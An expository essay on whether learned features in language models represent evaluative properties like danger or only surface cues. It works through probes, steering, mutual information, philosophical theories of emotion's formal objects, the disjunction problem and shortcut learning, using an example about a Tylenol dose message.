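# What Makes a Neural Network Feature Represent Value Rather Than Surface Cues

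## Learned features, representation and correctness

An evaluative feature is a pattern of activity inside a trained neural network that researchers take to represent an evaluative property, such as danger, harm or offensiveness. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure gradually adjusts until the program does a task well. Features form during training without anyone programming them in, and interpretability researchers look for them afterwards by comparing the network's internal activity on different inputs.

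Large language models learn mainly by predicting the next piece of text in human writing. In that writing, danger usually appears alongside alarming words, certain topics and frightened people. A feature that becomes active around dangerous things may therefore represent the danger itself or only something that usually accompanies it. Philosophers have long asked the same question about minds, for instance about what a state of fear represents.

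Take a message to a chatbot: "I just took X mg of tylenol for my back pain". Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, varied X between safe and dangerous amounts and found that emotion features inside the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed in strength with the number. Suppose that one such feature is low at 500 mg and high at 8,000 mg, about twice the usual daily limit for an adult. Its high value could represent any of these:

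- **Words or numbers:** the text has a large figure next to "mg" and the name of a drug.
- **A topic:** the text is about doses of medicine.
- **Danger as described:** the situation in the text is a dangerous one, whether or not the text is true.
- **A human reaction:** a person would feel fear here.
- **A rater's verdict:** the people whom developers pay to judge text for training would flag this message.
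- **Danger itself:** the user is in danger.

The large figure and the medical topic are surface cues, which are non-evaluative properties of the input that tend to accompany an evaluative one. The fear and the flag are facts about people. All six normally occur together at 8,000 mg, so the increase in the feature's activation at that dose is consistent with it representing any of them.

### Features, probes and steering

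A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each layer of the network computes a list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer takes as input. A list of several thousand activations specifies a point in a space with several thousand dimensions, called the activation space, just as three numbers specify a point in ordinary space. A direction in the activation space is also a list of numbers, one for each activation. In this literature, a feature is a pattern of internal activity whose strength varies with some property of the input. A feature is often a direction in activation space, and it is strong when the activations lie far along that direction.

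A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property off the activations. In the commonest form it is a weighted sum. Suppose that a layer produces only three numbers, and that a probe for danger has the weights 0.5, −1 and 2 and a constant of −1. If the 500 mg message produces the activations 2, 1 and 0.3, the score is

0.5 × 2 − 1 × 1 + 2 × 0.3 − 1 = −0.4

and if the 8,000 mg message produces 2, 0.5 and 1.5, it is

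0.5 × 2 − 1 × 0.5 + 2 × 1.5 − 1 = 2.5

The logistic function turns these scores into probabilities of danger, here 0.40 and 0.92. To set the weights, researchers take examples that people have labelled as dangerous or safe and adjust the weights until the probabilities match the labels. They then test the probe on examples held back from training. Researchers can also find a direction without training a classifier. Sofroniew and colleagues had the model write stories about characters who feel a given emotion, averaged the activations over those stories, and subtracted the average over the stories for all the emotions. The result is a direction for that emotion.

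Researchers can also use a direction to steer the network, by adding a multiple of it to the activations while the network is running and watching how the output changes. Half of the direction above is 0.25, −0.5 and 1. Adding this to the activations for the 500 mg message gives 2.25, 0.5 and 1.3, which raises the probe's score from −0.4 to about 2.2 although the message still mentions a harmless dose. If the chatbot now urges the user to call an ambulance, the direction has some influence on how the network handles such messages.

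### Reading information off a network, and the network's own use of it

Machine-learning researchers often call any internal activation a "representation". Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, point out that philosophers of mind require a state to play the right kind of role in the system, and that covarying with some feature of the world is usually not enough. The claim that a network "represents danger" therefore raises three questions. Can an observer read information about danger from the activations? Does the network use that information? Is the state that carries it about danger, or about something else?

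"Information" has an exact sense here. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, takes it as mutual information, the amount by which knowing the activations reduces uncertainty about the property:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

Here Z is the property, h is the activations, and H measures uncertainty. If half of all messages are dangerous, H(Z) is 1 bit. If we can always tell from the activations with 90% confidence whether a message is dangerous, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the activations carry 0.53 bits about danger. A low enough probe error guarantees that the activations carry some minimum amount of information about the property, which is why Harding accepts a successful probe as enough to show that they carry it.

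Showing that a network's activations contain information about a property proves little. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) shows, under a mild assumption, that the activations contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence does. The network can make that information easier to extract, but much of it may already be easy to extract from the words alone. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) replaced the activations with static word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers computed from the words it tends to occur with. Each text was represented by the average of its words' vectors, ignoring word order. On short stories that convey one of twelve emotions without naming it, these averages separated each emotion from the other eleven with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.88. (AUC is the probability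 that a random story with the emotion scores above a random story without it; 0.5 is chance.) The stories came from an independent replication of Anthropic's procedure, because Anthropic had not released its own stories, and the comparison does not address steering results. Still, a probe that finds fear in a story may be detecting the vocabulary of fearful stories. The Tylenol messages are harder to explain this way because only the number changes between them, although the number is also a surface cue.

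A network can also encode information that has no effect on its output. Suppose a fourth activation always equals the dose, but every weight leading out of it is zero. A probe can read the dose from this activation perfectly, yet changing the activation has no effect on the chatbot's answer.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks on natural language inference, the task of classifying whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They trained one set of networks only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, about 70,000 in all, so tense could not help to tell one answer from another. A probe still recovered tense from new sentences with 82.8% accuracy, against 50% for chance. For a network of the same design trained on an equally large sample with mixed tenses, accuracy was 82.9%.

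Much of the information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which were pretrained. In a related comparison, starting with random vectors instead lowered accuracy from 82.5% to 61.4%. The control is slightly imperfect because an automatic parser did the sorting, and it agreed with the standard tense labels only about 89% of the time. The result shows that a probe can score just as well when training did not reward the network for keeping the information that the probe detects, but it does not prove that the later layers left the tense information unchanged.

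Finding out whether a network uses information about a property requires intervening on its activations. Harding's test is to reduce the information they carry about that property, leave them otherwise unchanged, and see whether performance gets worse. Leaving the rest unchanged is difficult because the same activations can carry information about several properties, so an intervention meant to reduce information about danger might also change information about topic. Harding therefore checks that probes for the other properties give roughly the same output after the intervention.

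In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) proposes that a state represents something if it carries information about it, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour towards the thing represented, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. Yetman's clearest example is a small network trained only on move lists from the board game Othello. Nanda and colleagues trained a probe that could classify a square as "mine", "yours" or empty from the network's activations. When they steered the network to flip one square from "yours" to "mine", its predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. Unchanged predictions would have shown less because, as Yetman notes, networks often contain backup routes that produce the same output when one route fails.

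Showing that a network uses a state doesn't answer the third question. Yetman discusses probes that Levinstein and Herrmann trained to separate true statements from false ones using the activations of the language model LLaMA. The probes were 72% to 97% accurate, but their accuracy fell sharply on negated versions of the same statements, in some cases to below chance, so they had probably detected something that correlated with truth in the training examples. Yetman replies, correctly, that such a state still carries information about truth, if indirectly. But that doesn't settle what the state is about, and Yetman stays neutral on what language models represent.

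The trouble is that any cause has causes of its own. Landau and Keren use the path from a dog to a brain state, which passes through reflected light and an image on the retina, and ask why the dog should count as what the brain state represents when the other stages cause it too. For the tylenol message the path runs from the tablets in the user's stomach through the user's memory to the typed figure. The feature covaries with all of them. (If a harmless dose can also raise it, there is a further difficulty, the disjunction problem: why call that a mistake about danger, and not a correct response to "danger or something like it"?)

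### Content, correctness and error

The terms "vehicle" and "content" separate the third question from the others. A vehicle is the internal state that represents something, and its content is what it represents to be the case. In a written sentence, the ink is the vehicle and the meaning is the content. Yetman warns that machine-learning researchers use "feature" for both, but in the sense defined above, a feature is a vehicle. Harding adds that the vehicle in a network is the whole pattern of activations over many inputs. Activations such as 2, 0.5 and 1.5 carry information only relative to some way of decoding the set they belong to.

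A representation's content sets its correctness condition, which is how the world must be for the representation to be accurate (or, for an emotion, how it must be for the emotion to fit its object). In *Do Emotions Represent Values?*, Schroeter, Schroeter and Jones give the example of Teddy, who is afraid of a monster under his bed. If fear represents danger, his fear has the content that the monster is dangerous, and it is inaccurate because there is no monster.

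Schroeter and colleagues also distinguish the content a state has by itself from the content someone reads into it. A red flag can stand for danger because people have decided to treat it that way, and aching muscles can serve as a sign of a good workout. People could take either to mean something else, so neither has what these philosophers call underived content. A researcher who labels a feature "danger" after looking through the texts that activate it most strongly has treated the feature like the flag. Changing the label to "overdose" would change nothing in the network. The label may still be useful, since a probe can work well as an alarm even if the state it detects has no content of its own. But if the feature does have underived content, some fact about the network and its history must fix that content, such as what the feature varies with or what training shaped it to do.

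Harding avoids part of this difficulty by stipulating the task on which we are explaining a system's performance. A representation is then incorrect, roughly, if it causes the rest of the system to treat an input as having a property that the input lacks. For example, a chatbot might treat a 500 mg dose as an emergency when it isn't one. Researchers can test for this kind of error, though whoever picks the task arguably also picks some of the representation's content.

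The candidate contents from the tylenol case differ in their correctness conditions, and they come apart on slightly different messages. Suppose that the feature is high on all three of these:

- "I just bought 8,000 mg of tylenol", about a box of sixteen ordinary tablets.
- "I just took 8,000 mg of tylenol", from a user who took 800 mg and typed a zero too many.
- "I have taken 500 mg of tylenol every hour since yesterday", which is true and dangerous, although neither ordinary readers nor raters do the sum.

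Suppose also that the raters' instructions are to flag any large amount of medicine.

| If the feature's content is | Bought 8,000 mg | Typed 8,000, took 800 | 500 mg every hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| a large figure next to a drug name | correct | correct | error |
| the topic of medicine doses | correct | correct | correct |
| danger as described | error | correct | correct |
| that a person would feel fear | error | correct | error |
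| that raters would flag the message | correct | correct | error |
| danger itself | error | error | correct |

Whether a feature's activity is right or wrong depends on what the feature represents. The possibility of error matters because it distinguishes representing something from merely carrying information about it. Wet pavement carries information about rain. If someone has hosed it down, a passer-by may wrongly conclude that it rained, but the pavement has made no mistake. Similarly, if a feature could never be wrong about danger, its activity would only carry information about whatever raised it, and could not misrepresent a harmless dose as dangerous. Harding requires only that misrepresentation be possible in principle, not that it ever occur.

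Yetman rejects even that as a criterion, arguing that errors in a representation do not match failures in behaviour. A driver who keeps to the highways does well with a map of Toronto that gets only the highways right, and a driver who holds an accurate map upside down gets lost. This is a sound warning against inferring misrepresentation from bad performance. Yet the first example relies on the notion of error it is meant to make dispensable, since the map has the side streets wrong however well the driver does. Yetman also objects that knowledge is a representational state and cannot be false. That is true of knowledge, but the belief involved could have been false had the world been different, and a correctness condition requires only that possibility.

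Error counts from a probe cannot show what a feature represents, because they depend on how the researcher has labelled it. A researcher who has labelled the feature "danger" will count the message about buying Tylenol as a false alarm. But if the feature represents a large figure next to a drug name, it responded correctly and the label is wrong. A theory of content has to give a reason, independent of the label, for deciding whether the mistake is in the feature's response or in the label.

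## Formal objects of emotion and whether a learned feature can have one

Philosophers use "formal object" for the evaluative property that a thing must have for an emotion toward it to be fitting. The formal object of fear is danger, that of anger is offensiveness, and that of grief is loss. Someone who fears a harmless dog is mistaken, whatever anyone calls the state, because the dog is not dangerous. If an evaluative feature also had a formal object, we could distinguish errors in the feature from errors in its label.

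### From Kenny to Teroni

Anthony Kenny brought formal objects into the modern debate with *Action, Emotion and Will* (1963), which argued against treating emotions as mere feelings beyond the reach of reason. A review of the book explains the idea through anger. We can only be angry with someone, and only for a fairly narrow range of reasons. Nobody can be angry at a benefit. If every possible object of anger is of kind x, so that it is contradictory to say I am angry because of something that is not x, then x is the formal object of anger. Kenny took the term from medieval philosophers. According to Mulligan's *Intentionality, Knowledge and Formal Objects* (2007), he credits them with the view that the formal object of fear is a future evil and that of envy is another person's good.

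Taken literally, Kenny's definition requires the object of an emotion to actually have the property. Ronald de Sousa objects in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* that this is too strong, since people get angry at innocent remarks. Kenny himself added that the object of envy need only be something the envious person believes to be good. But Mulligan replies that we can admire a gesture without believing anything about its value, and that a creature with no concept of value might still have emotions. On de Sousa's own definition, the object need not have the property, and the person need not believe it does. The emotion implicitly ascribes the property to its object, and this lets us make sense of the emotion.

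Philosophers use formal objects to tell types of emotion apart, to explain why an emotion makes sense, and to state when it is fitting. In *In What Sense Are Emotions Evaluations?*, Deonna and Teroni illustrate the first use with sadness. People are sad about things as different as a death, a failed exam and a melting glacier, but in each case they take the thing as a loss. Researchers reason in much the same way when they name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most and looking for what, for example, a house fire, an overdose and a snarling dog have in common.

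A formal object isn't quite enough to identify an emotion, because fear is not the only state concerned with danger. Magalotti and Kriegel point out in *Emotion, Epistemic Assessability, and Double Intentionality* that a person can believe that scuba diving is dangerous, wonder whether it is, or even hope that it is, without fearing it. Teroni (2007), in *Emotions and Formal Objects*, also doubts that formal objects tell emotions apart, though he still gives them other fundamental roles.

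The choice of word matters too. De Sousa calls the formal object of fear "frightening", and he admits that such definitions look circular. Being frightening also isn't the same as being dangerous. Taking 500 mg of Tylenol every hour for a day is dangerous, but it won't frighten a reader who hasn't done the sum. A feature that represented the frightening would represent a human reaction. (If "frightening" means "worth fearing", we still have to say what is worth fearing.)

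An emotion makes sense to us once we see how its object could strike the person as having the relevant property. Müller (2017), in *How (Not) to Think of Emotions as Evaluative Attitudes*, illustrates this with the claim that Sam is angry about Sally's remark but not because he finds it at all offensive, which sounds incoherent. Müller concludes that Sam must first see the remark as offensive and then respond with anger, and he reads Kenny the same way. Teroni disagrees and holds that emotions respond to non-evaluative reasons. On his account, fear of a dog responds to facts such as the size of its teeth, and the person doesn't first have to be aware that the dog is dangerous. If he is right, a feature can respond to non-evaluative facts and still have an evaluative formal object.

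Fittingness is a narrow kind of correctness that is easy to confuse with justification. Deonna and Teroni (2022) separate the two with an example in *Emotions and Their Correctness Conditions*. If a reliable friend tells you that a distant relative has died, but the relative is alive, your sadness may be justified but it isn't fitting. If an unreliable friend tells you the same thing and happens to be right, your sadness is fitting but may be unjustified. A fitting emotion also doesn't have to be useful or morally good. Fear of a real danger is fitting even when it makes escape harder.

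If a user took 800 mg of Tylenol but typed 8,000, a high danger feature is like the sadness over the living relative, because the evidence supports it but there is no danger. A researcher who counts this as a false alarm is scoring fittingness (whether there is real danger), while one who counts it as a success is scoring justification (whether the evidence supports the response).

### The dog, its teeth and the danger

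A fear's particular object is the thing it is about. According to Magalotti and Kriegel, we assess an emotion's particular object for its formal object. To find out whether Joe's fear of a snake is correct, we check whether the snake (the particular object) is dangerous (the formal object).

The dog's teeth and ferocious bark are non-evaluative features that make it dangerous, or at least make it seem so. They are neither the particular object of the fear nor its formal object. De Sousa says the fear is mistaken if the dog is a Shih Tzu, because the target doesn't fit the formal object. Surface cues differ from features like teeth because they accompany the danger without contributing to it.

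| | Fear of a dog | A danger feature on the Tylenol message |
|---|---|---|
| Particular object | the dog | the dose that the user took |
| What makes it dangerous | its teeth and temper | more of the drug than a liver can safely process |
| Formal object | danger | danger, if the feature has a formal object |
| What only accompanies the danger | a "beware of the dog" sign | a large typed figure, alarming words |

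A network that reads text encounters dangers only through words, so its features can respond to danger only through surface cues. The same is true of a pharmacist who answers the phone at a poison centre, and her thoughts can still be about the danger to the caller. Relying on surface cues therefore doesn't by itself prevent a state from being about danger.

An emotion's object also differs from its cause. De Sousa describes someone who gets annoyed at an innocent remark because he has been drinking. The drink caused the annoyance, but its object is the remark, and in particular an insulting quality he imagines in it. That quality can't have caused the annoyance, because the remark doesn't have it. Likewise, a researcher can raise a feature's activation by steering the network, but this doesn't make the feature about the researcher.

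### From fitting to representing

Many philosophers go further and claim that fear represents its object as dangerous. Milona, in *The Attitudinalist Challenge to Perceptualism about Emotion*, defends the most popular version, perceptualism, on which emotional experiences essentially involve representations of value that are felt and are not beliefs. It is tempting to derive this claim from fittingness:

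1. Fear of a thing is fitting if and only if the thing is dangerous.
2. For fear to be fitting is for it to be accurate, in the way that seeing a red kite on a roof is accurate if there is one there.
3. A state represents whatever has to be so for the state to be accurate.
4. So fear of a thing represents the thing as dangerous.

Schroeter and colleagues reject the second step, using salivation as a counterexample. Salivation evolved to help us digest food, so it is fitting when there is food to eat and unfitting when there isn't, but it is very implausible that salivating represents anything as food. Fleeing is likewise fitting when a predator is nearby, but it doesn't represent the predator. Any biological state with an evolved function has a fittingness condition of this sort. We can therefore treat the fittingness of fear as accuracy only if we already have grounds for thinking that fear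 represents something, and the argument was supposed to provide those grounds.

Mulligan gives a different counterexample, belief, which plainly does represent something. A belief that it is raining is correct if and only if it is true that it is raining, but the belief is about rain, not truth. If judging that it is raining included judging that this judgement is true, it would also include judging that the second judgement is true, and so on without end. So a state need not represent the property that we use to assess it. Deonna and Teroni likewise hold that danger belongs to the kind of attitude that fear is, not to fear's content.

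A perceptual theorist can reply that salivation and fear are fitting in different senses, because evidence can justify fear. The same is true of jealousy. We call someone's jealousy irrational if his only evidence is that his partner smiled at a waiter, but we withdraw the charge if he has better evidence. Magalotti and Kriegel observe that nobody defends nausea or a tickle this way, and salivation is surely like nausea in this respect.

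People also sometimes fear what they sincerely judge to be harmless. Milona compares this to a perceptual illusion, in which things look different from how we believe them to be. The comparison makes sense only if fear presents its object as dangerous. Salivating at a cake one knows to be plastic is not like an illusion, because salivation doesn't present the cake as being any particular way.

This is a good reply, but it abandons the original argument. The evidence that fear represents danger now comes from how fear interacts with evidence and belief, and having a fittingness condition contributes nothing. Sensitivity to information isn't enough either. A diner who learns that the stew has gone off may stop salivating, and we still wouldn't say that his saliva had represented the stew as fresh. (Schroeter and colleagues' own test is whether attributing value to a state explains anything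 that its mechanism leaves unexplained.)

The reply also transfers only partly to networks. It makes no sense to ask what reasons a direction in activation space has, but something like the conflict with belief is possible. Suppose a user asks how to kill a frozen program, the danger feature is highly active, and the chatbot gives the right command without treating the request as dangerous. This resembles an illusion that the rest of the system discounts. But we would see the same thing if the feature represented only the word "kill", so the conflict is evidence of misrepresentation only if we have some other reason to think the feature represents danger.

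### What a learned feature would need

Being learned does not by itself prevent a feature from having a formal object. In *The Rationality of Emotion* (1987), de Sousa proposed that people learn their emotions from "paradigm scenarios", situations that teach a child both what sort of thing an emotion is about and how people normally respond to it. These scenarios fix the emotion's formal object. Human writing contains many descriptions of dangers and how people respond to them, so a language model's training text provides something comparable, although a child takes part in the scenarios and the model is trained only on descriptions of them.

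A feature would need a target to have danger as its formal object. According to Schroeter and colleagues, fear has one element that represents danger and another that represents the thing feared, and together they attribute danger to that thing. Behaviour alone does not establish that a system does this. They imagine a robot that could pass for a person in conversation by looking up every response in a giant table. It has no internal state that stands for danger or attributes it to anything, although some philosophers would say that it represents danger because it behaves as if it did.

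A minimal pair can test whether a danger feature has a target. Suppose a text begins "The green bottle holds weedkiller and the blue bottle holds milk" and continues with either "Ana drinks from the green bottle" or "Ana drinks from the blue bottle". The two versions differ by one word, and neither "green" nor "blue" is alarming. If the feature is equally active at the end of both, it responds to the mention of weedkiller but does not represent what Ana drank as dangerous. It is then more like an anxious mood than like fear. De Sousa holds that every emotion has a formal object if it has any object at all, and moods may have no object.

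The feature would also need a standard that it can fail to meet, so there must be a reason to count high activation in the absence of danger as a mistake about danger. The high activation alone doesn't provide that reason, because we can salivate when there is no food without being mistaken about food. We can name the standard for fear because we already know that the state is fear, whereas all we know about the feature is what a researcher has called it.

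Suppose the direction Sofroniew and colleagues derived from stories about frightened characters activates strongly on a story about Teddy, who is afraid of a monster under his bed. If the direction represents danger, it is wrong because there is no monster, but if it represents that someone is afraid, it is right. Concluding that its formal object must be danger because it is named "afraid" would base the standard of correctness on the label. A function could provide an independent standard, as in Jesse Prinz's view that emotions register bodily changes whose function is to track values.

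The last requirement is a concern, because things are dangerous to someone, and in ordinary fear the danger is to something the frightened person cares about. This idea is much older than Kenny. Aquinas, in *Of The Object Of Fear*, cites Augustine's remark that we fear only losing what we love and have, or not getting what we hope for. Milona quotes the philosopher Robert Roberts making a similar point. The psychologist Magda Arnold defined appraisal, the evaluation that gives rise to an emotion, as the process that determines what a situation means for an individual. Pål-Wallin, in *Affective Engagement*, even makes fittingness relative to the person who has the emotion, because he thinks emotions express our cares and commitments.

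These claims involve someone who is in danger and someone who cares, who are often the same person. Magalotti and Kriegel give an example about joy that makes the concern easy to see. Bob is happy that the Red Sox have won a baseball game, which puzzles Alice because Bob doesn't like baseball. When he tells her that his cousin plays for the team, his happiness makes sense to her, though the score hasn't changed. She can see that the win is good for Bob without caring about it herself.

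### Danger to the user, to a character and to the system

In the earlier example, a user writes "I just took 8,000 mg of tylenol". The dose is the target, and the user is the one in danger. The user presumably cares about surviving, and so do the developers who trained the chatbot to respond well. None of this requires the network to care. If the feature represents the dose as dangerous to the user, whether it is correct depends on the dose and the user's body. If the user took nothing and was only testing the chatbot, the feature is wrong.

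Now suppose that a novelist pastes in a chapter in which a character called Mara swallows 8,000 mg of Tylenol. No real person is in danger, so a feature that represents the user as being in danger is wrong, while one that represents Mara as being in danger in the story is right. We can't tell which of these a feature represents from how strongly it activates, since it may activate equally on the chapter and on a real report of an overdose while other activations carry the information that the chapter is fiction. The chatbot's response is better evidence. Continuing the chapter with Mara's collapse suggests that it has attributed the danger to the character, whereas urging the novelist to call an ambulance suggests that it has attributed the danger to the user.

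Stories also let us separate danger from concern. If the character who overdoses is instead a villain every reader wants dead, he is in as much danger as Mara was, but readers don't fear for him. A feature that represents danger should be as active for him as for her. If it is active only for characters readers like, it probably represents the readers' fear.

The hardest case is a message such as "We will delete this model tonight". Deletion is a danger to the model only if it would be bad for the model, and people disagree about whether anything can be bad for a neural network. If nothing can, a feature with the content "I am in danger" is wrong whenever it activates strongly on such a message. But human writing contains many threatened people and a fair number of threatened robots, so the feature may instead represent that a person would be afraid here, or that a character in this position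 would be in danger. Strong activation therefore doesn't show that deletion would be bad for the network.

### A network with nothing at stake

From the requirement of concern one can construct an argument that no feature in a neural network has danger as its formal object:

1. A state has danger as its formal object only if the danger threatens something that the subject of the state cares about.
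2. Nothing is at stake for a neural network, so it cares about nothing.
3. So no state of a neural network has danger as its formal object.

The first premise is plausible for fear. We do fear for strangers, but that seems to show only that our concerns are wide.

The second premise depends on what a concern is. If a reliable disposition to protect users is enough, then a chatbot that reliably urges people who have taken an overdose to get help has a concern for them. But by a similar standard, a thermostat that reliably keeps a room at 20 degrees cares about the temperature, and hardly anyone thinks it does. If caring requires that things can go well or badly for the one who cares, a protective disposition isn't enough, and the premise may well be true of current networks.

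Even if both premises are true, a network can still represent danger to others. The pharmacist at the poison centre may be too tired to feel anything for the caller, but she still knows that 8,000 mg is a dangerous dose. Her state is a belief, so its formal object is truth, and danger is part of its content. Similarly, in the scuba-diving case, someone can believe that diving is dangerous without feeling fear. A danger feature could resemble the pharmacist's belief rather than the caller's fear. It would then have no evaluative formal object in the strict sense, which applies to emotions, but it would have a correctness condition that involves danger.

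A defender of the argument can answer that the pharmacist cares about other things, such as her own health, and that this is how she understands what danger is. Something that had never cared about anything might only be able to repeat other people's verdicts. This is a serious answer, but it is much stronger for offence and loss than for danger. An overdose of Tylenol can destroy a person's liver whether or not anyone cares, and a network could in principle keep track of which doses do so. Offence and loss depend far more on people's concerns. The win was good for Bob only because of his cousin, and the disappearance of an old coat is a loss only to someone who valued it. A feature for loss would have to track what other people care about, and in training text the most common sign that someone cared about a thing is that they were upset to lose it.

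## The disjunction problem when value and cue occur together in training

A feature learned from such text may respond to upset people when nobody has lost anything, or to alarming words when nobody is in danger. The philosopher Jerry Fodor showed in *Psychosemantics* (1987) that it is hard to justify calling such responses mistakes if a state's content depends only on what causes it.

On the simplest causal theory, a state represents cats if and only if its cause is always a cat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) explains Fodor's objection with the case of Joan, who sees a small fox and believes that there is a cat. Her belief seems false, but under this theory it can't represent cats alone, because a fox caused it. Its content has to be something like "a cat or a small fox", which is true of what Joan saw. The theory therefore can't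 account for error, because anything that seems to cause the state by mistake becomes part of what the state represents.

Roche and Sober's *Disjunction and Distality* quotes Fodor on the disjunction problem. He says that a causal theory must recognise two kinds of case in which A and B both cause a symbol. In one, they both cause it because it means "A or B". In the other, it means A and is false when B causes it. The causes are the same in both cases, so we can't tell the cases apart by listing the causes.

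Suppose a danger feature is strongly active on a report of a house fire and also on the message "This hot sauce is deadly, my mouth is on fire". If the feature represents danger, it misrepresents the hot sauce message, but if it represents "danger or alarming wording", it is correct both times. The disjunctive reading is implausible for Joan, who would change her mind if the fox came closer. It is less implausible for a feature, because nothing guarantees that the categories a network learns match ours. Roche and Sober allow that some states may have contents that are never false, but they rule out a theory on which no state could ever misrepresent anything.

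Some activations of a danger feature when no danger is present are not errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* points out that the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" makes people think of dogs without giving them any false belief. Similarly, "What is the opposite of safety?" might activate a danger feature because the chatbot needs the concept to answer. A researcher shouldn't count such activations as false alarms, although a causal theory still has to explain why these questions aren't part of the feature's content.

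### The causal chain and the grain of content

Roche and Sober distinguish the disjunction problem from the distality problem, which is to explain why a state represents the dog and not the retinal image, when both cause the state. The disjunction problem concerns a logical relation (if there is a dog, then there is a dog or a fox), whereas the distality problem concerns a causal one. A danger feature could likewise represent the user's description of the danger or the tokens, since both are also in the causal chain.

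The chain is a particular problem for language models because the tokens settle the activations. A true report of an overdose and a false one produce exactly the same activations if the whole text is the same. In the language of probability, the tokens screen off the danger:

Pr(feature high | tokens, danger) = Pr(feature high | tokens, no danger)

Suppose a feature represents whichever cause most reliably activates it. This rule can favour danger over "danger or alarming wording" if real dangers activate the feature more often than alarming words alone do, but it will never favour danger over the tokens. Roche and Sober examined eight theories that determine content purely by probabilities and causes, along with 240 hybrids. Some could handle the disjunction problem and some the distality problem, but none could handle both. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) raises the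 similar question of whether language models represent causal information about real things or only the syntax of words and the patterns in which they occur.

Even if we decide that a feature is about the user's situation and not the text, we still have to say which property of that situation it represents. Fodor's example is a frog that snaps at flies. Suppose that the flies are the only small, dark, moving things in the frog's pond. If the frog's visual state represents flies, snapping at a moving pellet is a mistake, but if it represents small, dark, moving things, it isn't. Tracing the causal chain doesn't settle which one it represents, because the same insect has both properties.

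The same difficulty arises with danger. A barbecue burning inside a closed tent is dangerous, can kill people, and is something a sensible adult would warn against. A message about a dog that has eaten a bar of dark chocolate describes a danger, but not to people. If a feature was trained only on threats to people, we can't tell from its past activations whether failing to activate on the message about the dog would be an error.

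### A worked example with 1,000 prompts

Suppose developers train a network to classify 1,000 prompts as dangerous or harmless. The 500 dangerous prompts all use alarming words, and the 500 harmless ones are all calmly worded. The network might learn to answer "dangerous" whenever the situation is dangerous, or it might learn to do so whenever the words are alarming.

Both readers score 100%. Half of the prompts are dangerous, so there is 1 bit of uncertainty about danger, and either reader's answer removes all of it. The training loss, the number that training is meant to reduce, depends only on the answers and the network's confidence in them. Since both readers give the same answers, their loss is the same. Adding another million prompts or testing on held-out prompts wouldn't change this if the prompts were of the same kind.

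Now replace 20 of the dangerous prompts with calm ones, such as "I've brought the barbecue into the tent to keep us warm tonight", and 20 of the harmless prompts with alarming ones, such as the hot sauce message. The wording reader gets 960 right, or 96%. The uncertainty that remains after hearing its answer is

H(Z | h) = −0.96 log₂ 0.96 − 0.04 log₂ 0.04 ≈ 0.24 bits

so its answer carries about 0.76 bits about danger. An error rate of 4% has cost it almost a quarter of the information.

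The lowest average loss the wording reader can reach is the same 0.24 bits, which it gets by giving each of its answers a probability of 96%. The danger reader can reach a loss of almost zero, so it now fits the training data better than the wording reader does. But a network could fit the data just as well by using the wording rule and memorising the 40 exceptions.

A third rule, which answers "dangerous" if there is either danger or alarming wording, corresponds to the disjunctive content. The three rules score as follows:

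| Prompts | Danger | Wording | Danger or wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000, wording always matches danger | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000, of which 40 are mismatched | 100% | 96% | 98% |
| the 40 mismatched prompts only | 100% | 0% | 50% |

A test set made up only of mismatched prompts separates the rules completely. Researchers build such sets for harmful requests, using harmless prompts that sound harmful. The disjunctive rule is right on all 20 prompts that describe a danger calmly and wrong on all 20 that sound alarming but are harmless. Its score of 50% needs to be broken down by prompt type, because a coin toss would do equally well.

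The wording reader scores zero on those 40 prompts, but its answers still carry a full bit of information about danger, because anyone who knew that it was always wrong could reverse every answer. Mutual information is the same whether the answers are always right or always wrong, so a full bit of information about danger doesn't show that a state represents danger correctly.

According to *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025), the computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that a learner can never choose between generalisations that fit the training examples by using those examples alone. It needs some other basis for choosing, such as a preference for simple rules, which Mitchell called a bias. The problem also arises in practice. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites work by D'Amour and colleagues showing that a training procedure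 can produce predictors that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently under stress tests.

The resulting feature may still have determinate content, because training ends with one particular set of weights, and these may fit one candidate better than the others even if the data didn't. Suppose the network reacts to "deadly" and "fire" but no part of it combines "barbecue" with "tent". Then it isn't detecting danger, and in principle we could learn this from the weights without trying a mismatched prompt.

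### Which rule networks tend to learn

*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2025) defines shortcuts as spurious rules that hold in the training data but fail in the real world. The wording rule would be one such shortcut.

When two properties predict the label equally well, networks seem to learn one better than the other. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained image networks on objects whose shape and colour, or shape and texture, both predicted the label perfectly. They then trained probes to recover each property from the activations. Colour was always much easier to recover than shape, and shape much easier than texture. The less recoverable property was sometimes harder to recover than before training. The same ranking already held in untrained networks, so the difference came partly from the design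 of the networks and the images themselves.

This puts a feature for danger at a disadvantage, because danger often depends on how several facts combine, while alarming wording can depend on a single word. In the story where one bottle holds weedkiller and the other milk, whether Ana is in danger depends on which bottle holds the weedkiller and which one she drinks from, and neither fact is enough alone. This kind of relation is called an exclusive or (XOR). *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a small two-layer network learning an XOR relation from data that also contain a simple cue. It proves that if the cue matches the label as strongly as possible, the network's feature for the cue eventually suppresses its feature for the XOR relation.

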